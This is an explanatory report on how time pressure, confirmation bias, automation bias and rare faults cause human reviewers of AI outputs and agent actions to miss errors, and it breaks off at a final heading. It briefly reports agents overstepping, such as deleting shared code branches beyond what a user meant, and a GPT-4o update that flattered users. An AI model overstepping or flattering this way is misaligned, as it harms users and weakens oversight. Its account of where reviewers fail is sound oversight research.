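# How time pressure and confirmation bias affect human safety reviewers

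## What is safety review, and what can go wrong in it?

Safety review is a check of an AI output, a code change, an agent's action or a product release before it takes effect, done by a person with the power to stop it. It is one part of human oversight, a term Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Oversight can continue while a system runs and after something has gone wrong, but review comes earlier, when a refusal can still prevent harm. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main protection against the dangers of high-risk systems, and AI companies ask staff, contractors and customers to act as reviewers.

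Reviewers miss some errors because they have too little time, and others because they expect the item to be sound and interpret what they read to fit that expectation. Both problems are older than AI, but they now occur in several different jobs.

### Four kinds of review

AI companies pay people to read and score what their models write or, in moderation, to hold back whatever breaks the rules. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on people who rate the output of Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic (the article is reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). One rater started with 30 minutes for each task. About six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate roughly 500 words per response, sometimes more. Google replied, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that raters provide external feedback and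 "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, a rater cannot stop any particular answer, and rating counts as safety review only where somebody acts on the scores, whereas a moderator who can withhold an answer clearly fits the definition.

Code review is software developers' version of safety review. A programmer submits a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), and one or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, and accept or reject it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described a change in which AI had fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in the mail view that people use nearly all the time. The team noticed the fault only after the change had gone in. Organizations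 disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review, while the guidelines of the security group OWASP and the Debian software project require it for every change.

A third kind of safety reviewer is the user of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long paused by default to ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of incidents, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant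 only the copies on their own machine. A user who is asked to approve a command has a line of text to judge it by, which may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the case of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Anthropic has since handed much of this work to an automated check, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves in high-stakes work, such as changes to production infrastructure.

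Release decisions involve fewer items and more people. Before OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, its staff weigh automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced testers, safety evaluations and a small user trial. In April 2025, some of the testers said that an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good and users in the trial liked the model, so the company launched it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days.

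### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is letting through a faulty or unsafe item, and a false alarm is flagging a sound one. Engineers who build automatic checkers call these "false negatives" and "false positives". Researchers report a detection rate and a false alarm rate together because a reviewer could avoid every miss by blocking everything, or every false alarm by approving everything.

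False alarms come to light sooner than misses. When a reviewer wrongly blocks a change or stops an agent, the person who wrote the change objects or the agent's user asks why it has stopped, and the reviewer gets a chance to reconsider. A miss produces an approval that at first looks the same as a correct one. People discover it only if something later breaks and somebody traces the damage back, as happened with the mail fault and with GPT-4o. Misses that do no visible damage, or whose damage people blame on something else, are never recorded.

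Approval rates alone do not show whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suspects that many of them click by reflex, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. But the company also acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, nearly all of which an attentive reviewer would approve too. Plans also invite objections of taste that routine commands do not, so the difference in rates suggests inattention but does not prove it.

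Even a deliberate effort to collect dangerous actions can miss the ones that reviewers failed to catch. When Anthropic assembled 52 real cases of its agent overstepping, it drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The collection therefore could not include a dangerous command that an employee approved and nobody later questioned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this point to whole organisations, where human scrutiny can weaken long before any particular failure gets past it.

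### Four causes of a miss

Suppose a company's AI system has written a 500-word reply to a customer's question about a painkiller. A reviewer has two minutes left to approve the reply or hold it back. The fourth paragraph gives twice the safe daily dose.

Time pressure means having less time per item than the reviewer would choose to take, whether because of a deadline, a timer or a long queue. Under time pressure alone, the reviewer reads the opening with care, skims the rest and never looks up the dose. The reviewer's judgement is sound, but part of the check is left undone. Time pressure appears to be common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. These are the impressions of developers at one company, where about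 9% of those invited took part, and they don't show how many faults got through.

Confirmation bias is the habit of searching for, noticing and weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. If a colleague has mentioned that the painkiller replies are always fine, our reviewer may spend the two minutes checking the claims that look right, find them on a reputable medical site, and explain away the odd figure in the fourth paragraph as a matter of tablet strength. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) describes the same bias in programmers, who write tests to confirm that their code works, when the purpose of a test is to reveal where it fails. The bias can also cause false alarms, since a reviewer who distrusts the AI system may find fault with a good reply.

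Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. The AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Our reviewer might approve the dose because the AI system usually gets medicines right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) classes this as an error of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice. Or the reviewer might approve it because an automatic fact-checker next to the reply shows no warning. This is an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem that the aid did not flag.

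Trust in a machine is itself a prior belief, so automation bias and confirmation bias overlap. A reviewer with confirmation bias keeps looking for evidence but favours whatever fits their belief, while a reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's verdict instead of looking. A borderline case comes from pathology, where specialists estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI recommendation that matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake. The researchers who ran it called this effect false confirmation. It would happen to our reviewer if they misremembered the safe dose and then saw the same wrong number in the reply.

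Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving a long run of mostly harmless requests. Suppose a reviewer has passed 140 replies since morning, almost all of them sound. Two minutes would be enough to look up a dose in the next reply, but the reviewer clicks "approve" after five seconds. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long string of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust in the agent. Anthropic has tested for this decline directly, with 1,053 paid testers.

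In principle, a researcher could tell the causes apart by changing one feature of the reviewer's situation and checking whether the reviewer now catches the dose.

| Cause | Change that should help | Change that should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Ten more minutes | Hiding the colleague's remark |
| Confirmation bias | Hiding the colleague's remark | Ten more minutes of the same lopsided search |
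| Automation bias | Hiding the fact-checker's result and the fact that an AI system wrote the reply | A rested reviewer who still sees both |
| Approval fatigue | Making this the first reply of the day | A longer time limit that the reviewer does not use |

In ordinary work, the causes of reviewers' misses usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed linked the growing volume of AI-assisted changes to pressure to hurry, fatigue, and colleagues who "rubber stamp" whatever they receive. Measuring how many misses each cause produces takes experiments rather than surveys, and many of the relevant experiments come from outside AI.

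### Borrowing evidence from other fields

Mitchell and colleagues note that research on how people oversee AI agents is only beginning, and they rely heavily on older work. They trace their main argument to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise draws on studies of vigilance (keeping watch for rare events) and on signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise.

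Evidence from other fields can inform AI safety review because the tasks are similar. Radiologists reading scans, baggage screeners watching X-ray images, fingerprint examiners comparing prints and testers looking for software bugs all judge items, often quickly, with some idea beforehand of what they will find. Researchers in these fields can also build sets of items whose true state they already know, which is rarely possible in everyday AI review. The evidence does have gaps. Mohanani and colleagues found 65 studies of cognitive bias in software engineering from 1990 to 2016, including 23 on confirmation bias, but very little research on remedies.

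Radiologists and fingerprint examiners spend years learning to recognize faults, while the person approving an agent's command may be a beginner. *What's the Difference?* cites a study of clinical decision support in which non-specialists were especially prone to accept incorrect AI recommendations, along with evidence that even medically trained users who understand AI can make mistakes. Studies of experts may therefore overestimate how well ordinary reviewers perform. Expertise can also be narrower than it appears. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who rely too heavily on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

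Reviewers' interests also differ. A baggage screener gains nothing by letting a particular suitcase through, but a developer who reviews an agent's commands is also its user and wants the task finished. The developer therefore has a motive to approve the commands, and most inspection experiments don't include such a motive.

The harm a miss could do affects how readily a careful person raises the alarm. Missing a tumour or a weapon can kill someone. In AI review, the harm ranges from a clumsy sentence in a chatbot's answer to the permanent deletion of a company's data. Even within code review, some mistakes are easy to reverse and others are not. An experiment that penalises every miss equally will fit some of these jobs badly.

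Even in the older fields, some reviewers learn of their mistakes more often than others. A later biopsy may show a radiologist that a reading was wrong, but a fingerprint examiner seldom learns whether a match was correct. AI review is closer to forensic work in this respect. In AI review, long texts and programs also often have no single correct version to check against, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can count misses.

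Unlike tumours, AI models may change because of what reviewers overlook. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train models on human approvals, the models may drift towards the confident, easily skimmed output that tired reviewers accept. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and they offer no measurement of it. The comparison with radiology also fits agents less well because they act over many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of human oversight assume a person receives the output of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories.

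Finally, faults are much rarer in some jobs than in others. Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are faulty, is tiny in baggage screening and probably low among agents' permission prompts. Faults are more common in code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents said that they ran into subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Findings about rare targets therefore apply most directly to the approval of agents' actions, and findings from software testing apply most directly to code review.

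## How do researchers measure whether reviewers catch errors?

Researchers can count a reviewer's misses only if they know which items are faulty, and in ordinary work nobody does. Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 AI outputs, 20 of them unsafe. The reviewer blocks 16 of the unsafe outputs, lets 4 through and wrongly blocks 99 safe ones, which leaves 4 misses among 1,885 approvals. A supervisor who rechecked 200 of those approvals at random would have about a 64% chance of finding no misses, and might conclude that there were none.

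### Planting known errors

Researchers put known faults, called planted errors, into the review queue and check whether the reviewer flags them.

Airports have used the method longest and on the largest scale. With threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

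The researchers wanted to know how many planted images it takes to judge one screener fairly, since some images are much harder than others. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. According to the testing standards they cite, 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but a score that could send someone for retraining should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test k times as long as one with reliability r has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images, or about 390. At this airport, where 2.9% of bags carried a planted threat, a screener would have to check more than 13,000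 bags to see that many.

The reviewer in our example caught 16 of 20 unsafe outputs, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 58% to 92%. A company that planted only 20 errors per reviewer therefore could not tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

Planted images are useful only if the screeners who find them also find real threats. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the images also did better in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was weaker, and one study they cite found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

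This airport's system recorded hits and misses on planted threats but no false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%. AIRPORT's *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003) warned that a screener can achieve security this way but lose efficiency. To measure false alarms, testers also have to plant items they know are sound.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at a hospital's breast cancer screening service caught known cancers. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Fifty showed cancer, and 50 came from women who had stayed free of it for at least two years. They gave each case a fictitious name and date of birth and kept the results out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried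 to file an abnormal report on it. They had consented to the study, but none reported recognising a planted case.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The reviewer of the 2,000 outputs catches 16 of the 20 unsafe ones, a detection rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 99 of the 1,980 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 16 of the reviewer's 115 flags, about 14%, are correct, so a colleague whose work the reviewer blocks will usually be right to complain. The share of correct flags is low despite the fairly low false alarm rate because there are 99 sound outputs for every unsafe one.

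The table compares this reviewer with four others who check the same outputs. The d′ column shows how well each reviewer tells unsafe outputs from sound ones.

| Reviewer | Unsafe outputs caught (of 20) | False alarms | Share approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 16 | 99 | 94% | 2.49 |
| Equally able, but flags only on stronger evidence | 12 | 25 | 98% | 2.49 |
| Flags 115 outputs at random | 1 | 114 | 94% | 0 |
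| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 99% | No finite value |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

The reviewer who flags at random approves as many outputs as the one who catches 16 errors. The inattentive reviewer's approval rate is one percentage point away from the perfect reviewer's. Someone shown only the approval rates would probably pick out the reviewer who catches 16 errors as the outlier. The share of correct decisions is also misleading, because approving everything is correct for 99% of the outputs, while the reviewer who catches 16 errors is correct for about 95%.

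Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell safe items from unsafe ones and how willing the reviewer is to flag an item. It assumes that each item seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Unsafe items seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, since some safe items look odd and some unsafe ones look fine. The reviewer flags any item whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold.

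Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the detection rate (or "hit rate") and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit) − z(false alarm)

c = −½ [z(hit) + z(false alarm)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. For our reviewer, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. So d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 using the unrounded values, and c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.64), or about 0.40. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards flagging if c is negative.

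The cautious flagger in the table has the same d′ and a c of about 0.99. This reviewer can already tell safe outputs from unsafe ones and is only reluctant to object, so training them to recognise unsafe outputs would address the wrong weakness.

A high criterion is sometimes sensible. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 would make the fewest mistakes on these outputs by setting c at about 1.85, but would catch only five or six of the 20. A criterion of 0.40 makes sense for someone who regards a miss as about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that wants a high detection rate for rare faults must therefore ask its reviewers to accept many false alarms, and must tolerate the resulting delays and complaints.

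The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faulty items (for the detection rate) or sound items (for the false alarm rate). This fix can mislead when there are few faulty items. For example, the reviewer who approved all 2,000 outputs unread gets a d′ of about 1.5, only because there were 20 unsafe outputs and 1,980 sound ones. Researchers who report d′ should also give the raw counts.

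### Why people miss more when errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of faulty items when such items are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, an artificial version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs when people can look for as long as they like, so a shortage of time does not explain it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

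The usual explanation is a shift in criterion, meaning that people can still tell a target from a harmless object but want more evidence before they report one. They may also give up the search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "nothing there" by 1.80, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 a large difference. Their sensitivity to the difference between targets and harmless objects did not reliably change. Whether the searchers were professionals or novices made no significant difference.

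The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The best evidence from professionals at work is Evans and colleagues' mammogram study. They planted cases that raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 planted cases, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the sitting. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the sitting, though that difference could be due to chance.

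Those rates give a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the sitting, which is the expected shift. But d′ also falls, from about 1.79 in the sitting to 1.37 in the clinic, so a change of threshold may not fully explain the difference. The settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic the radiologists worked under ordinary conditions and believed patients were waiting for results, while in the sitting they knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, which would make low motivation an unlikely explanation for the result. They could not test prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

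*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport officers.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. Such lapses can look like a change of criterion. Suppose our reviewer starts to approve every fourth output unread. The detection rate falls from 80% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 3.75%. That raises c from 0.40 to 0.76 and lowers d′ from 2.49 to 2.03, even though the reviewer applies the same threshold as before to the outputs they read. A high c can therefore result from either reluctance to flag outputs or lapses of attention.

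How much the effect applies to AI review depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start counting milder cases as members of the rare category. People who approve an AI agent's commands seldom learn that an approval was wrong, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. However, the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they had no immediate feedback on a normal report.

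A reviewer may also face faults that are common overall, though each kind is rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less reason to care than professionals do, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a detection rate averaged over all kinds of fault could hide a very low rate for one of them.

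Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can itself change the detection rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, and giving feedback on each, improved detection in the 250 ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that detection improved mainly for targets resembling the planted ones. Planting errors may therefore help reviewers catch more real ones, but a company that plants errors often will measure a higher detection rate than its reviewers would achieve without them. Evans and colleagues spread their cases over nine months for this reason.

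### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers can't tell from a low detection rate whether the reviewer's expectations caused the misses. To find out, they can ask what someone believes, present a piece of evidence, and ask again.

A change in a reviewer's confidence needs to be compared with the change that the evidence justifies. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an output is sound, or odds of 9 to 1. An automatic check then gives a warning that is three times as common for faulty outputs as for sound ones. The odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the check had instead given an all-clear of the same strength, the odds should have risen to 27 to 1, or 96%. An unbiased reviewer would therefore lose 15 points of confidence after the warning but gain only 6 after the all-clear. If the reviewer drops only to 88% after the warning, that is a sign of confirmation bias, because the warning justified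 a drop to 75%.

Researchers can make this calculation only when they know how strong the evidence is. Often they don't, and they compare how people respond to advice that agrees with them and advice that doesn't. When the judgement is a number, they can use the advice weight:

advice weight = |final − own| / (|final − advice| + |final − own|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, regardless of sign. Suppose a reviewer estimates 40, sees an AI system's estimate of 60 and settles on 55. The reviewer moved 15 points and stopped 5 short of the advice, so the weight is 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the reviewer did not move, 0.5 means the final answer is halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means the reviewer adopted the advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* with pathologists, who made their own estimates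 two weeks before seeing the AI system's.

The formula ignores direction, so if the reviewer had reacted against the advice and dropped from 40 to 30, the weight would be 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as for a reviewer who had moved a quarter of the way towards it. The weight is also unstable when the advice is close to the reviewer's own estimate. With an estimate of 40 and advice of 42, moving one point towards the advice gives a weight of 0.5, yet people who judge the same item twice without advice often differ by more than that. If the advice matches the estimate exactly and the reviewer does not move, the formula divides zero by zero. These problems matter most for confirmation bias, where researchers need to measure how people treat advice they already agree with.

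A high weight does not show bias by itself. A reviewer who gives a weight of 0.75 to advice from a system that is usually more accurate than they are may be acting sensibly. A better test of bias compares the weights that the same person gives to equally good advice that agrees or disagrees with their own view.

### What laboratory measures leave out

Laboratory experiments typically differ from the job they imitate in several ways. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 people who had never worked as screeners and who received course credit or nine euros. Half of the X-ray images contained a gun or a knife, which made threats far more common than at any airport. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag each person had searched before answering,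 which a detection rate alone does not measure.

People in an experiment also know that somebody is checking their answers. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know they are being observed shift their criterion to avoid mistakes. Becker and colleagues report that filming searchers improves their overall detection but doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Planted errors reduce the problem of observation but don't eliminate it. The airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, though not which bags were tests, so their scores are probably somewhat better than they would be without monitoring.

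Mistakes in laboratory studies harm nobody. A participant who misses a simulated bomb loses at most a few points, and one who raises a false alarm doesn't delay any passengers. The best criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, so people may set a different one at work even if their sensitivity is the same. Laboratory results are probably a better guide to which conditions make review harder than to how many faults a particular team will miss.

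Finally, experts may disagree about what counts as an error. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists looked back at the earlier scans of 1,225 women whose cancer a later screening had found. They judged that the first reader had missed the cancer in 22% of cases, while another 32% showed only minimal signs. Counting those as misses too would raise the total to 54%. The radiologists also knew that each woman had cancer. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows the outcome. Knowing the outcome can also affect accident reports.

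Disagreement matters more when faults are rare. Suppose the experts who label our 2,000 outputs correctly identify the 20 unsafe ones but wrongly label 1% of the sound ones as unsafe. This adds about 20 sound outputs to the list of unsafe ones, so about half the list is wrong. If our reviewer flags 16 of the truly unsafe outputs and perhaps one of the mislabeled ones, the measured detection rate is about 43%, while the true rate is 80%.

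## How much does time pressure reduce the errors reviewers catch?

Time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors because it makes them decide on less evidence. Psychologists often describe this kind of decision-making as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. A reviewer facing a deadline may lower the threshold or run out of time before the evidence reaches it.

### How a deadline produces misses

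Suppose the reply about the painkiller makes five factual claims, which the reviewer checks one at a time. From experience, the reviewer expects one reply in ten to contain a single wrong claim, which could equally be any of the five. Each claim that turns out to be correct lowers the chance that the reply is faulty. After k correct claims:

chance of a fault = [0.1 × (5 − k)/5] / [0.1 × (5 − k)/5 + 0.9]

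The chance that a reply is faulty starts at 10% and falls to about 8% after the reviewer checks one claim and finds it correct, 6% after two and 4% after three. A reviewer who approves a reply once the chance drops below 5% therefore stops after three claims and misses two faults in five. A hurried reviewer who accepts 7% stops after two claims and misses three in five. A timer that runs out after the second claim has the same effect, even on a reviewer who wanted to continue.

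A reviewer can stop as soon as they find a fault, but they must check the whole item to rule one out. Psychologists call this self-terminating search. A shorter time limit therefore mainly affects items in which the reviewer has not yet found a fault. The example predicts extra misses and no extra false alarms because it assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a claim they have checked. In practice, a reviewer who reads faster may well misjudge some claims, so false alarms could rise too.

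### Five seconds or ten per bag

Rieger and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit in their luggage-screening experiment. They gave 24 novice screeners ten seconds for each X-ray image and the other 21 five seconds. Each screener judged 240 images. For half of the images, an automated aid first showed a green or red signal to indicate whether it had detected a threat.

| | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
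|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Detection rate | about 94% | about 85% |
| False alarm rate | about 14% | about 18% |
| Sensitivity (a variant of d′) | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Average time to clear a safe bag | about 6.5 seconds | about 4 seconds |

Halving the time raised the miss rate by 9.4 percentage points, from about 6% of threats to about 15%, and the false alarm rate by 4.0 points. The approximate figures are based on the averages that Rieger and colleagues published. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in the analysis of accuracy, but the shift in criterion (how readily people reported a threat) was.

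Participants with ten seconds took only about 6.5 seconds to clear a safe bag, so most of them had time to spare. The five-second limit gave people less time than they would have chosen to take. In safe bags, participants with less time uncovered less of the image before they answered. In bags with a threat, they uncovered about as much as the others but moved faster, and they missed more weapons.

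Rare faults mostly shift a reviewer's criterion for flagging an item, but time pressure also lowered sensitivity. Hurried participants became worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, as well as more reluctant to raise the alarm. Encouraging hurried reviewers to flag more items would therefore catch some of the faults they miss, but with more false alarms than reviewers with enough time would raise.

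The experiment's scoring rule may account for part of the increase in misses. If a participant didn't answer in time, the researchers recorded "no threat", so a timeout counted as a miss on a dangerous bag and as a correct answer on a safe one. A review queue that releases items when time runs out would have the same weakness. Holding those items instead would turn the misses into delays.

In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats appeared in the same quarter of the image. Participants with ten seconds found threats equally well wherever they were. For those with five seconds, the detection rate was 4.8 percentage points higher in the usual quarter than elsewhere, which suggests that they relied more on where they expected a threat to be. Researchers have used face matching and software testing to test whether time pressure also strengthens a belief that an item is sound.

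The automated aid lowered participants' accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%. The aid was right 85% of the time, less often than participants working alone. Rieger and colleagues deliberately made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss threats, as safety equipment usually is. In each block of 60 images, it missed one of the 30 threats and wrongly flagged eight of the 30 safe bags.

Judging from the published averages, participants found about 90% of the threats with or without the aid, but their false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 17% with it. The aid flagged 29 of every 30 threats, so participants who found only 27 must have missed some that it had flagged. Participants also searched less of the safe bags when they had the aid.

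Participants relied on the aid no more under high time pressure than under low. Rieger and colleagues cite earlier experiments with much tighter limits, in which hurried people followed an aid more closely and benefited when it was highly reliable. In the luggage experiment, the hurried group's accuracy of 83.7% was close to the aid's own 85%. Always following the aid would not have lowered the hurried group's overall accuracy, but it would have lowered the slower group's by about five points.

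The experiment compared only two time limits, so it can't show how quickly detection falls as the limit shrinks. The mouse-controlled window also prevented participants from noticing weapons in their peripheral vision, which may have made the shorter limit reduce detection more than it would at an airport.

### Fewer faults in total, more per hour

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers. It cites a survey of 226 people, who named time pressure more often than any other obstacle to software reviews. Among the papers that measured outcomes, nine linked time pressure to lower quality and three found the opposite, though in two of those three the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the nine were also weak. Quality often meant the number of defects in finished software or the satisfaction of clients, which depend on how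 people write code as well as how they check it, so controlled experiments on checking are more informative here.

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, asked 130 students to test software by hand. Some had a fixed two hours and others had no time limit. The students with two hours found fewer defects each, but more per hour. Five of them, using ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one tester with no time limit who used 9.9 hours. However, the two groups worked in somewhat different settings, and when several people test the same program, they report many of the same defects, so someone has to sort out the duplicates.

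A second experiment, reported in *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), had 54 students look for defects in requirements, the documents that state what a piece of software must do. The requirements described a cash machine and an online shop, and the students wrote test cases at the same time. Most took part twice, once under time pressure and once without it. The researchers created the pressure by reducing the reward for slower work, multiplying a student's points by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, 1.0 for 45 minutes and 0.2 for 85 minutes. Under pressure, students found more defects per hour, a medium-sized effect (0.65 standard deviations). They found fewer defects in total, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

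Reviewers under time pressure can find fewer faults in total but more per hour, because reviewers tend to find the easy faults first. Faults differ greatly in difficulty. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite a study in which people noticed superfluous lines of code more than five times as often as missing ones. If a document contains ten faults and a reviewer finds four in the first half hour and two more in the second, stopping after half an hour would lower the total from six to four but raise the rate from six per hour to eight.

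| | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 4 | 6 |
| Faults found per hour | 8 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 6 | 4 |

The hurried reviewer looks a third more productive but misses six of the ten faults instead of four. If one of the ten is dangerous, and is as easy to find as the others, the chance of missing it rises from 40% to 60%.

Whether the faster pace is worthwhile depends on what happens to the documents that a slower reviewer doesn't reach. Suppose a reviewer has two hours and four such documents, with 40 faults in total. Spending an hour on each of two documents finds 12 faults, and spending half an hour on each of the four finds 16. If all four documents go out after two hours, the faster pace is better, because 24 faults get through instead of 28. But if the deadline can move by two hours, the reviewer can spend an hour on each document, and only 16 faults get through.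 Counting faults found per hour would favour the faster pace in both cases.

Spreading the same hours over more people doesn't always help. Mäntylä and Itkonen also report that in software inspections, one person reading for four hours found 18% of the defects, while two people reading for two hours each found 16% between them. The students in these experiments were all trying to find as many defects as possible, whereas a safety reviewer has to decide about each item and may be responsible for a single disastrous miss.

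### When mild pressure does no harm

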